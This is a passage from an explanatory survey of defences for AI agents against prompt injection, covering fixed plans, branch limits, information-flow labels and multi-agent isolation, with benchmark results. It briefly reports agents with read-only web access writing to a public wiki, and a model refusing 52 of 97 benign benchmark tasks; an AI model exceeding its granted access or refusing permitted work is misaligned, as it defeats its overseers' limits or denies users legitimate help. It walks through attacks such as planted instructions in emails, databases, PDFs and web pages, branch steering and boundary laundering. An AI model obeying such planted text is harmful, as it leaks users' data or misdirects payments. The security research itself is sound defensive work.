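In a separate test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that are hard to express as checks on single calls, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often agents make such mistakes.

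A plan can also obey every security rule without completing the user's task. CaMeLoT can therefore have a model extract the required actions from the request, and code then turns those actions into rules. The model identified exactly the right set of actions with lasting effects for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

### Fixed plans for agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They normally need to see the screen before every action, which seems incompatible with planning in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) introduced CaMeL-NOVA, an adaptation of CaMeL for these agents in which the planner anticipates what might appear on the screen.

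Each part of the plan follows the same sequence. A quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "the login page is open", and returns yes or no. The interpreter then takes the matching branch and performs its click or keystrokes. For a click, the vision model supplies the button's coordinates.

These plans are much longer than those for agents with well-defined tools. An average AgentDojo plan had 52 lines of code, five tool calls and four branches, while an average CaMeL-NOVA plan had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. In any one run, about half of the plan was fallbacks that the agent did not use.

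The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 139 of the 369 tasks (37.7%), including 30 that OSWorld counts as successes by default. The main results cover the other 109 tasks and the corresponding sets for two smaller models, so they measure how much of each model's ability remained under isolation.

| Model operating the screen | Tasks | Completed on first attempt | Completed within five attempts |
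|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 42% | 65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% |

The five-attempt figures assume there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. Retrying is harmless for tasks such as changing a font, but not for tasks such as making a payment. The ordinary version of Claude was also limited to 15 steps per task. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, so the loss compared with an unrestricted agent is probably larger than the 15-step results suggest.

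On the whole benchmark, UI-TARS scored 24.4% as an ordinary agent and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, but with CaMeL-NOVA it had three attempts and a much stronger model as the planner. Its first-attempt score with CaMeL-NOVA works out to 22.0%. The planner mattered more than the model operating the screen. All three screen models scored within about three percentage points of each other when given five attempts at the same 60 tasks. Better planners may therefore recover some of the lost ability without weakening the isolation.

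### Branch steering

Adding branches makes a fixed plan more useful, but it also gives an attacker more sequences to choose from. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. The attacker makes the quarantined model return false information, so the interpreter follows a harmful branch already in the approved plan.

Suppose the kettle retailer's agent checks returns on a warehouse website. Its plan is to refund the customer if the site shows that the kettle has arrived, and otherwise to ask her to send it. If an attacker can make the quarantined model report that the kettle has arrived when it hasn't, the executor refunds a customer who still has the kettle. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the planner wrote both branches.

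Policies on tool calls are harder to apply here than in CaMeL's original setting. A tool called `send_email` has a clear purpose, but a click at given coordinates might open a preview or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check what the first reported. Both defences missed some attacks, and stricter versions rejected more legitimate actions.

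*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and medicine doses. Many of the attacks try to change a value or a destination within an otherwise approved action. Of the 74 attack configurations the researchers could run on existing agents, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 (87.8%) succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection against these attacks.

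The researchers designed the attacks to exploit this weakness and ran each configuration once per agent, so these rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. It is also puzzling that 89% of the attacks that tried to add actions absent from the plan succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, since a fixed plan should prevent such additions. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the specified harm occurs, so some of these attacks may have caused the harm through steps already in the plan.

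### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues propose a defence called COBRA, which limits every branch of the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. The planning model first writes a branching program. In a second call, it specifies which sites, operations and argument values each branch may use. Both calls use only the user's request and descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.

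During the run, the interpreter chooses a branch and activates its limits, in addition to the limits of any enclosing branch. The branch's permissions expire when the agent leaves it. COBRA checks the web requests and tool calls that result from the agent's clicks, because these identify the operation more clearly than the clicks do. For example, if a branch permits a payment of $40, COBRA blocks a request for $80.

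In the warehouse case, COBRA could restrict the refund branch to £40 for order 4417, but it would not verify that the kettle had arrived. If permission to act depends on a fact that only untrusted content can establish, the planner is supposed to ask the user before fixing the plan. It asked in 20 of 22 test cases where the request lacked an important value.

None of STEER-Bench's 199 attack runs succeeded against the complete system. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 succeeded (87.4%), which suggests the limits produced most of the improvement. On the same tasks without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's usefulness and wrongly blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 runs.

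The 97% measures the effect of adding limits to an agent that already has a fixed plan. Performance drops more when compared with an ordinary agent. On 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld with additional tools, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both model roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts for each task. With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS operating the screen, combining five candidate plans into one program raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

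COBRA's limits depend on how accurately the planner interprets the request. The researchers wrote the correct limits for 30 cases by hand, and COBRA's matched in 28. Of the other two, one was too strict and one permitted an unauthorised operation.

Precise limits also require a description of what each website can do. Without one, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there. Restricting sites alone blocked all five WASP attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the user had chosen. With descriptions of the sites, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the wording of a permitted comment, which these rules cannot check. Few sites publish such descriptions. The researchers built a tool to generate them, and its descriptions covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks.

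COBRA checks each request separately and does not count repetitions. If a payment goes through but its confirmation never arrives, a fallback branch could make the payment again. The researchers did not test this case. The retailer's refund workflow would therefore need its own check for an earlier refund.

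## Labelling data and checking each action against rules

Even when a fixed plan determines which steps an agent takes, an attacker's account number can end up in a planned payment, or private data in an email to a stranger. Information-flow control deals with both problems by recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Computer scientists worked out the theory for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

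Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps for applying the technique to agents. Software attaches a label to every item the agent takes in. It then carries the labels over to anything derived from those items. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy that defines which labels the call may have. The model does not set the labels, so persuasive text in an email cannot make the email trusted.

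The agent can choose one step at a time, without a complete plan, because the code checks each step based on the data that could have influenced it.

### How labels combine

A label has two parts. One says whether the data is trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and the other lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read the result. Costa and colleagues write this operation, called the join, as $\sqcup$. For labels $(i_1, R_1)$ and $(i_2, R_2)$,

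$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is $\mathbf{T}$ only if both parts are $\mathbf{T}$. The labels form a lattice, an ordering from less to more restrictive. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

In the kettle refund, suppose the customer, the support team and the finance team may read the order record, but only the customer and finance may read the bank details. Both come from the shop's own systems and are trusted. A message that draws on both has the label

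$$(\mathbf{T}, \{\text{customer, support, finance}\}) \sqcup (\mathbf{T}, \{\text{customer, finance}\}) = (\mathbf{T}, \{\text{customer, finance}\}).$$

It may therefore go to the customer and to finance, but not to support.

This applies even if the message says only "Your refund is on its way". Once a model has read the bank details, software cannot reliably tell whether they influenced a given sentence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking data precisely through a language model an open challenge and concludes that, for now, a model's output must carry the labels of all its inputs. The software therefore keeps one label for everything in the model's context. Each new item the model reads can make this label stricter, and everything the model writes receives the label in force at that point.

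The rule can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are $\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be a permitted reader and the agent could send him the reply.

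### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies in May 2025. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

The trusted-action policy governs consequential actions such as payments. Let $\ell_f$ be the context label when the model chose the call, and let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be the labels of its arguments. The call may run only if

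$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathbf{T}, \cdot\,).$$

The dot means that any set of readers is allowed. Under this policy, untrusted data cannot influence the decision to act or the values the tool receives.

The permitted-flow policy governs where data may go. If $C$ is the set of people who will receive a message and $S$ is the set of permitted readers of its contents, the call may run only if

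$$C \subseteq S.$$

Under this policy, an attacker can still trigger a message, but the message cannot reveal data to anyone who was not already allowed to read it.

A tool that only sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. If the context is trusted, no outsider has influenced the decision, so the software treats the disclosure as intentional. A user may want to send a confidential document to a new supplier, for example. If the context is untrusted, an attacker may have prompted the message, but it can go only to permitted readers. The software therefore blocks a message only when untrusted data may have prompted it and a recipient lacks permission to read it. Security researchers call this arrangement robust declassification.

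That combination occurs in an attack on coding assistants that researchers demonstrated around 2025. An attacker posts a request on a public software project, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the request, looks up the private information and posts it as a public comment. In a system that labels data, the agent's context is labelled both untrusted and private by the time it tries to post, so the policy blocks the comment.

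The either-or rule is weaker against the model's own mistakes. In a trusted context, an agent that confuses two email addresses may send confidential data to the wrong person, and the check will allow it. A designer can require sensitive tools to satisfy both policies, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests for the tool that adds participants to a calendar event. This prevents more accidental disclosures but also blocks some disclosures the user wanted.

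### The refund before and after the agent reads the email

Suppose a member of the support team asks the agent to refund order 4417. The agent looks up the order and the bank details, then opens the customer's email to check why she returned the kettle. Before it opens the email, its context label is $(\mathbf{T}, \{\text{customer, finance}\})$. If everyone involved may read the email, the label then becomes $(\mathbf{U}, \{\text{customer, finance}\})$. Only the trust part changes, which affects three of the five calls below.

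| Tool call | Before the email | After the email |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another order | Runs | Runs |
| Send the bank details to finance | Runs | Runs, because finance may read them |
| Send the bank details to support | Runs, because the context is trusted | Blocked |
| Send the bank details to an outside address | Runs, because the context is trusted | Blocked |
| Pay £40 | Runs | Blocked |

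If the email contains a planted request for bank details or a larger payment, the policies stop the agent from carrying it out. They also block payment of the £40 that the shop owes.

In this case the agent could pay before opening the email. But when a customer emails to request a refund, the email prompts the payment and supplies the order number. A strict trusted-action policy would therefore block every refund requested by email.

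Keeping the email in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern, stops its text from tainting the context, but the order number is still untrusted. If the planning model reads the word "refund" that the quarantined model chose, that word is untrusted too.

The policy has to allow some exceptions, and a careless one makes the attack possible again. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues checked the label of a payment call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that policy, `pay($ACCOUNT, $AMOUNT)` could run with an account number from a malicious email, as long as the planning model had not read the email.

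A better policy sets a separate rule for each argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. For the refund, the account and the amount must come from the shop's records. The order number may come from the email because the executor checks that the order belongs to the sender and that a refund is due. The policy also needs an exception that lets the one-word category influence the call. With these exceptions, the labels keep the attacker's account number out of the payment, but only the workflow's checks establish that the shop owes the money.

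### How FIDES hides, inspects and extracts data

An agent that reads everything directly can no longer use its consequential tools once it opens one untrusted email. Hiding every tool result avoids this, but it also hides harmless data that the model could use. FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, hides a value only if reading it would make the context label stricter. It can do this field by field, so in a list of emails the planning model might see the arrival times while the subjects and bodies stay in variables.

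| Operation | What the planning model receives | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a value | A variable name | The value keeps its label, and the context label does not change |
| Inspect a variable | The value itself | The value's label joins the context label |
| Extract an answer with the quarantined model | The name of a new variable | The answer takes the join of the context label and its inputs' labels, and the context label does not change |

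Suppose the refund agent has hidden the email in a variable, `$EMAIL`. It can extract an order number into another variable, `$ORDER`, and its context stays trusted, though `$ORDER` itself is untrusted. If the agent inspects `$EMAIL` instead, its context becomes untrusted for the rest of the run.

Extraction never makes data more trusted, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted. However, FIDES can add an answer's type to the answer's label, so a policy can make an exception for one-bit answers and still refuse free text.

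### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attack against FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark when policy checks were on. None succeeded against the basic agent, which doesn't hide data, when it had the same checks. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the basic agent. The security therefore comes mainly from the policies, while hiding data lets the agent do more work under them.

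The zero depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair test of whether enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its data correctly. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text shown to the user, such as a planted recommendation to visit a certain place, because the policies were not meant to stop them.

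With checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. The table gives the completion rates for o1.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
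| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES did worse than the basic agent only on the travel tasks. The policies for those tasks let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked, so the basic agent lost little by reading everything. FIDES still had the extra work of handling variables.

Costa and colleagues also report that, with checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent when both used o1, and 23.7 points fewer when both used GPT-4o. These differences measure only the difficulty of working with variables. Turning the checks on lowers completion further because they block some tasks outright. Averaged over the four settings, an unprotected basic agent completed 84% of tasks with either model, while FIDES with checks completed 61% with o1 and 50% with GPT-4o. Even a model that handled variables perfectly could not complete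 a task that the policy forbids, such as making a payment described in an untrusted file.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the descriptions were stored in variables that it didn't inspect. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. No untrusted data had influenced the decision, so every check passed, but the checks didn't test whether the decision was sensible.

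### Labels for web pages

FIDES relies on tools with known effects, such as sending an email or creating a calendar event, but a click in a browser may open a link or delete an account. A shopping page may also contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, so a single label for the page would be either unsafe or far too strict.

In SPIDES, the browser system that Zverev and colleagues built, website operators label individual parts of their pages. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts, and the software treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. It assumes she has accounts only on the listed sites. A click on a listed site could do anything her account allows, so it must satisfy the trusted-action policy. A click on any other site is allowed if it satisfies either policy.

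The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they built and labelled themselves, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that once the model had read an attacker's text, the attacker could choose its output. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models, all from 2026. Between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that checks only data moving between sites. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

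The design needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, from a simulated user who never made a mistake. The results therefore show what it can do with correct labels and an ideal user, but provide little evidence about how many real websites would supply the labels.

### Flowsh and the command shell

A command shell is a text interface for running programs, and coding agents use one constantly. A single command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers, so software cannot reliably predict the command's effects from its text. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that watches what each command does and checks the effects before they become final.

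1. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and gives it the agent's context label.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. Flowsh joins their labels into the command's label.
3. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies them to the real files only if the policy allows it or the user approves.
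4. Flowsh cannot take back a network request once a server has received it, so the proxy checks each request before sending it.
5. Flowsh attaches the final label to the command's output and to the files it changed. The file labels persist, so later sessions inherit them.

For a command $c$ that opens the files $F(c)$ and contacts the servers $E(c)$, the final label is

$$\ell_{sh}(c) = \ell_{ctx} \sqcup \ell_{arg} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F(c)} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E(c)} \ell(e),$$

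where $\ell_{ctx}$ is the agent's context label and $\ell_{arg}$ covers any variables in the command.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to compare a private design document with published work. A PDF the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a software package that would send the private document to an attacker. Reading the PDF makes the agent's context untrusted, so Flowsh holds back the installation, which would change protected files. Flowsh would also stop the package from sending the document.

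Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the page's address can contain a message. Kim and colleagues point to OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but used that access to write to a public wiki.

The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks they had designed, and on 19 attacks under the same worst-case assumption about the model. They ran one version of the test with an ideal approver answering requests and another with nobody answering. They compared Flowsh with a lax sandbox that permits everything, a standard sandbox modelled on the settings of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and a simple labelling system that treats every command's output as untrusted and confidential.

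| System | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple labelling | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh's advantage over simple labelling comes from tracking which files and servers each command uses. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks without attacks, it needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, while the lax sandbox needed 9.7. Flowsh completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.5% for the lax sandbox, partly because it ends every program a command has started when the command finishes, so servers cannot keep running in the background.

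Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of the office and software tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. An agent that mostly reads outside material would therefore need frequent help. Flowsh takes 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer overall.

### Assigning the right labels

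All these guarantees depend on people labelling data correctly. If the shop marked the whole order record as trusted, including a delivery note that customers write, an instruction planted in the note would enter a trusted context and the payment check would pass. The shop needs to label the note separately.

Forgotten labels are just as dangerous. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It warned that FIDES treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The later default is safer against prompt injection, but if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, the permitted-flow check will still treat the records as public.

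Some systems assign labels automatically based on the data's source. GitHub's connector for agents can mark everything in a public project as public and untrusted, and everything in a private project as private and trusted. This saves work, but it would mislabel as trusted any text that an employee copied into a private project from an outsider's bug report. It can be just as hard to determine who can read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, but somebody may have shared it more widely.

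If a browser user's list of trusted sites omits one where she has an account, SPIDES treats her private data there as public and does not require a trusted context for clicks. If she adds a dishonest site to the list, its operator can label an attacker's text as trusted.

### When labels block too much

Labels also tend to spread until the agent can do little. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the context label can quickly become too restrictive as data passes through model calls. In Microsoft's toolkit, one untrusted bug report in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Flowsh has a similar problem within a single command, because it counts a file as read even if a program only opens it, and a confidential file opened at the end affects the labels of files written earlier.

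*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured how much strict checking reduces task completion for an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance. The SPA system checks the labels of every argument and rejects the plan before the first step if any call would break a policy. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced attack success to zero but also lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Task completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks pass outside data to actions that require trusted input. SPA also does not let the planner revise a rejected plan.

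More precise tracking would help. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model produced it without the other messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. This could let an agent follow outside documentation or release selected facts. But the estimates can be wrong, and attackers could look for cases where they are.

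### What the choice of action reveals

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose the refund agent reads a confidential fraud score and uses it to choose between two tools. One sends the customer a standard refund notice, and the other sends a notice that her case is under review. Neither tool takes arguments and neither notice contains the score, so a check on the data being sent finds nothing confidential. The customer can still work out from the notice whether the shop suspects her.

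Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into an observable result. The property does not cover what an observer can infer from which tools ran, or in what order. A choice between two tools reveals at most one bit, but twenty such choices can distinguish $2^{20}$ (about a million) possibilities, which is enough to reveal a six-digit code.

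*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 cases in which data influenced an action only through the agent's decisions. FIDES detected 17, while the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, detected 37. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers designed the test and FIDES was never meant to cover these flows, but the result confirms that this gap in FIDES's coverage matters in practice.

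Preventing such leaks entirely would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after an agent had read confidential data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. SPA goes further than FIDES by giving every step in a branch the label of the condition that selects it. In the refund example, both notices would inherit the label of the fraud score. Because the customer may not read the score, SPA would reject the plan. The shop could avoid the leak by sending every customer the same acknowledgement and leaving the fraud decision to a separate process, though a customer who never received a refund would eventually guess the outcome.

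## Passing work between restricted agents

Hidden data, fixed plans and labels each restrict a single agent, but many systems divide a job among several agents. In these systems, an orchestrator takes the user's request and gives parts of it to specialists, such as one agent for a database and another for messages. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such a failure with agents that each ran CaMeL, the design in which a planning model writes a program before the agent reads outside data.

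### How a database entry became an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a parent agent calls a child agent as if it were a tool. The user deals only with the agent at the top. Each child treats its parent as its user, so it trusts any instruction the parent sends.

The researchers' test system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

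1. The orchestrator's program asked the database agent for the applicants' records.
2. The database agent ran its query and returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its planning model did not read them.
3. The orchestrator's program had the quarantined model summarise the records and stored the summary in a variable. The orchestrator's planning model did not read them either.
4. The program pasted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
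5. The notification agent's planning model read that whole sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the outside address.

The first two agents ran the same programs with or without the planted instruction. The notification agent also followed a plan based on its user's request, as CaMeL requires, but by then the request contained untrusted data. The researchers call this failure boundary laundering.

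Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. In a setup called OMNI-Leak, text planted in public data is meant to make a database agent query a private database as well. When every agent ran CaMeL, this attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five trials are few, but the design explains the result, because the database agent had fixed its queries before it read the public data.

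### When separate guarantees do not combine

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that boundary laundering is possible in a broad class of systems. The system must have at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. For each agent, there must also be requests that make it call any given tool and return the result, and requests that make it use any given tool's result in a call to any other tool. Child agents count as tools. Under these conditions, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property.

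The proof starts with an agent that has an untrusted tool. This agent must have either a child or a parent. If it has a child, some request makes it call the tool and put the result into the child's instructions. If it has a parent, the parent can call the agent once, receive the untrusted result, and call the agent again with instructions that contain that result. In both cases, untrusted data helps determine an agent's plan.

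The proof shows only that at least one request exposes the system, not that every request does. It also assumes that each agent turns the text it receives into a plan, so it doesn't cover a child agent that accepts only an order number and the name of an approved workflow, and then runs steps written in advance.

### One channel for instructions and one for data

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, keeps CaMeL's flexible planning but splits each call to a child into two parts. Suppose the kettle retailer has an orchestrator and a separate payments agent. With ordinary CaMeL, the orchestrator's program might contain this call:

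```
payments_agent(f"Deal with this refund request: {summary}")
```

The payments agent's planning model would read the summary, along with any instruction that survived from the customer's email. With multi-CaMeL, the call would look like this:

```
payments_agent(
    message="Refund the order stored in 'order_id'.",
    variables={"order_id": order_id},
)
```

The child's planning model reads only `message`. Its program can fetch the order number while it runs, but the planning model doesn't receive it.

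The parent's planning model has instructions to put anything that came from a tool into `variables`. Because the model may not follow them, the interpreter that runs the program enforces the rule by refusing any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also passes the child a record of each value's source and permitted readers, so that a policy on the child's tools can take account of data the parent collected.

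The separation restores control-flow integrity for the whole system. Replacing each call to a child with that child's plan produces one large program, which depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which existing branch the system takes, such as which of two prepared messages a child receives. It can also supply harmful values through `variables`, such as an attacker's account number, unless a policy blocks the payment.

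The current interpreter inherits a gap from CaMeL. As *The LLMbda Calculus* points out, it can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value, so `message` could contain such a value. The guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree that communicate through calls and replies. Agents that share files, exchange messages through a queue or remember earlier conversations can pass on untrusted text in other ways.

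Other researchers would carry more information across these boundaries. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes labels that follow data from agent to agent and that a model's explanation cannot remove. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose recording everyone whose information influenced an action and allowing it only if all of them have permission to perform it. If $X$ is the set of those people and $P(u,a)$ means that person $u$ may perform action $a$, the permitted actions are

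$$\mathrm{Permitted}(X) = \{\, a : P(u,a) \text{ for every } u \in X \,\}.$$

Each new influence can only shrink this set. The rule fails if copying hides an author. In their example, a trusted employee, Ava, copies an attacker's text into a new document, and the system records only Ava as the document's author. They therefore require every document's recorded authors to include those of its sources.

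For the retailer, this rule would block a general payment that a customer's email had influenced, since customers may not make payments from the shop's account. But the shop could give customers permission to trigger the approved refund workflow, which pays them only what the shop owes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove their guarantee assuming that the record of influences is complete. In their AgentDojo runs, agents only read data, so the runs provide no evidence of how the system performs when agents take consequential actions.

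### Attack success with five models

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark into MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four specialist agents and added an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to separate agents for email, calendar and files. The change barely affected difficulty. Without CaMeL, the five models completed an average of 71.0% of ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and 71.7% in MultiAgentDojo.

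The table gives the attack success rate over 949 attacked task instances for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

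Most of the reduction came from protecting each agent separately. About nine attacks remained in 4,745 runs, and all of them involved boundary laundering. In one, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted text from a website into its instructions to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person.

Nine cases are too few to show how much boundary laundering matters in practice. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed work to each other could target that step. The earlier demonstration with the job applicants is better evidence of the danger, and the proof gives stronger support for the claim that multi-CaMeL removes it.

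### What the separation costs

The researchers measured task completion on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist. Completion rates on the other 112 were as follows:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
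| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Protecting each agent separately lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, the average drop was 13.4 points, with Fable 5 losing about 21 and GPT-5.5 about 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points with multi-CaMeL, while two models did slightly better with it than with separate protection. The margins of error are mostly between 7 and 9 points.

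The losses were larger on MultiAgentDojo. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% without CaMeL to 73.2% with separate protection and 66.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 38.1% and 24.7%, respectively. Stronger models generally lose less, but even GPT-5.5 lost about 20 points with multi-CaMeL.

Fable 5's results on this benchmark are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. The researchers suspect it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Without CaMeL, it still completed 69.1% of all 97 tasks, so the 52 presumably include tasks it refused in only some settings. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of protection. Refusals may also have lowered its attack success rate, because an agent that refuses a task is unlikely to carry out the attack planted in it.

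Most failures under both forms of protection occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. This problem can be hidden in a run that appears successful, as happened in the website task. In a multi-CaMeL run that the researchers describe as completing the task, the orchestrator's program contained praise for the design and content of both sites before the agent had opened either one. The planted instruction had no effect. The program took one person's email address from her website to invite her to Slack, but nothing on either site could influence the feedback.

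### Whether stronger models make the separation unnecessary

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo with no special architecture, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. A company using either model could reasonably ask why it should complete fewer tasks to block attacks that rarely or never succeed.

Other tests show models improving. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Software around the model can provide some of this protection. For example, Anthropic tested the later Fable 5.1 with classifiers that can block a request and send it to an older model.

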